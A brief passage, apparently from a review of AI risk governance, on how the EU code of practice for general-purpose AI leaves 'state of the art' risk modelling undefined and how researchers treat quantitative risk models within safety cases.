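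Current rules don't force developers to settle these questions. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining that phrase, and it allows estimates in words as well as numbers. Jackson and colleagues regard quantitative models as evidence within a safety case, not a replacement for one. They also describe Touzet and colleagues' approach, which calls for deterministic guarantees against unacceptable events and probabilities for the remaining risks.
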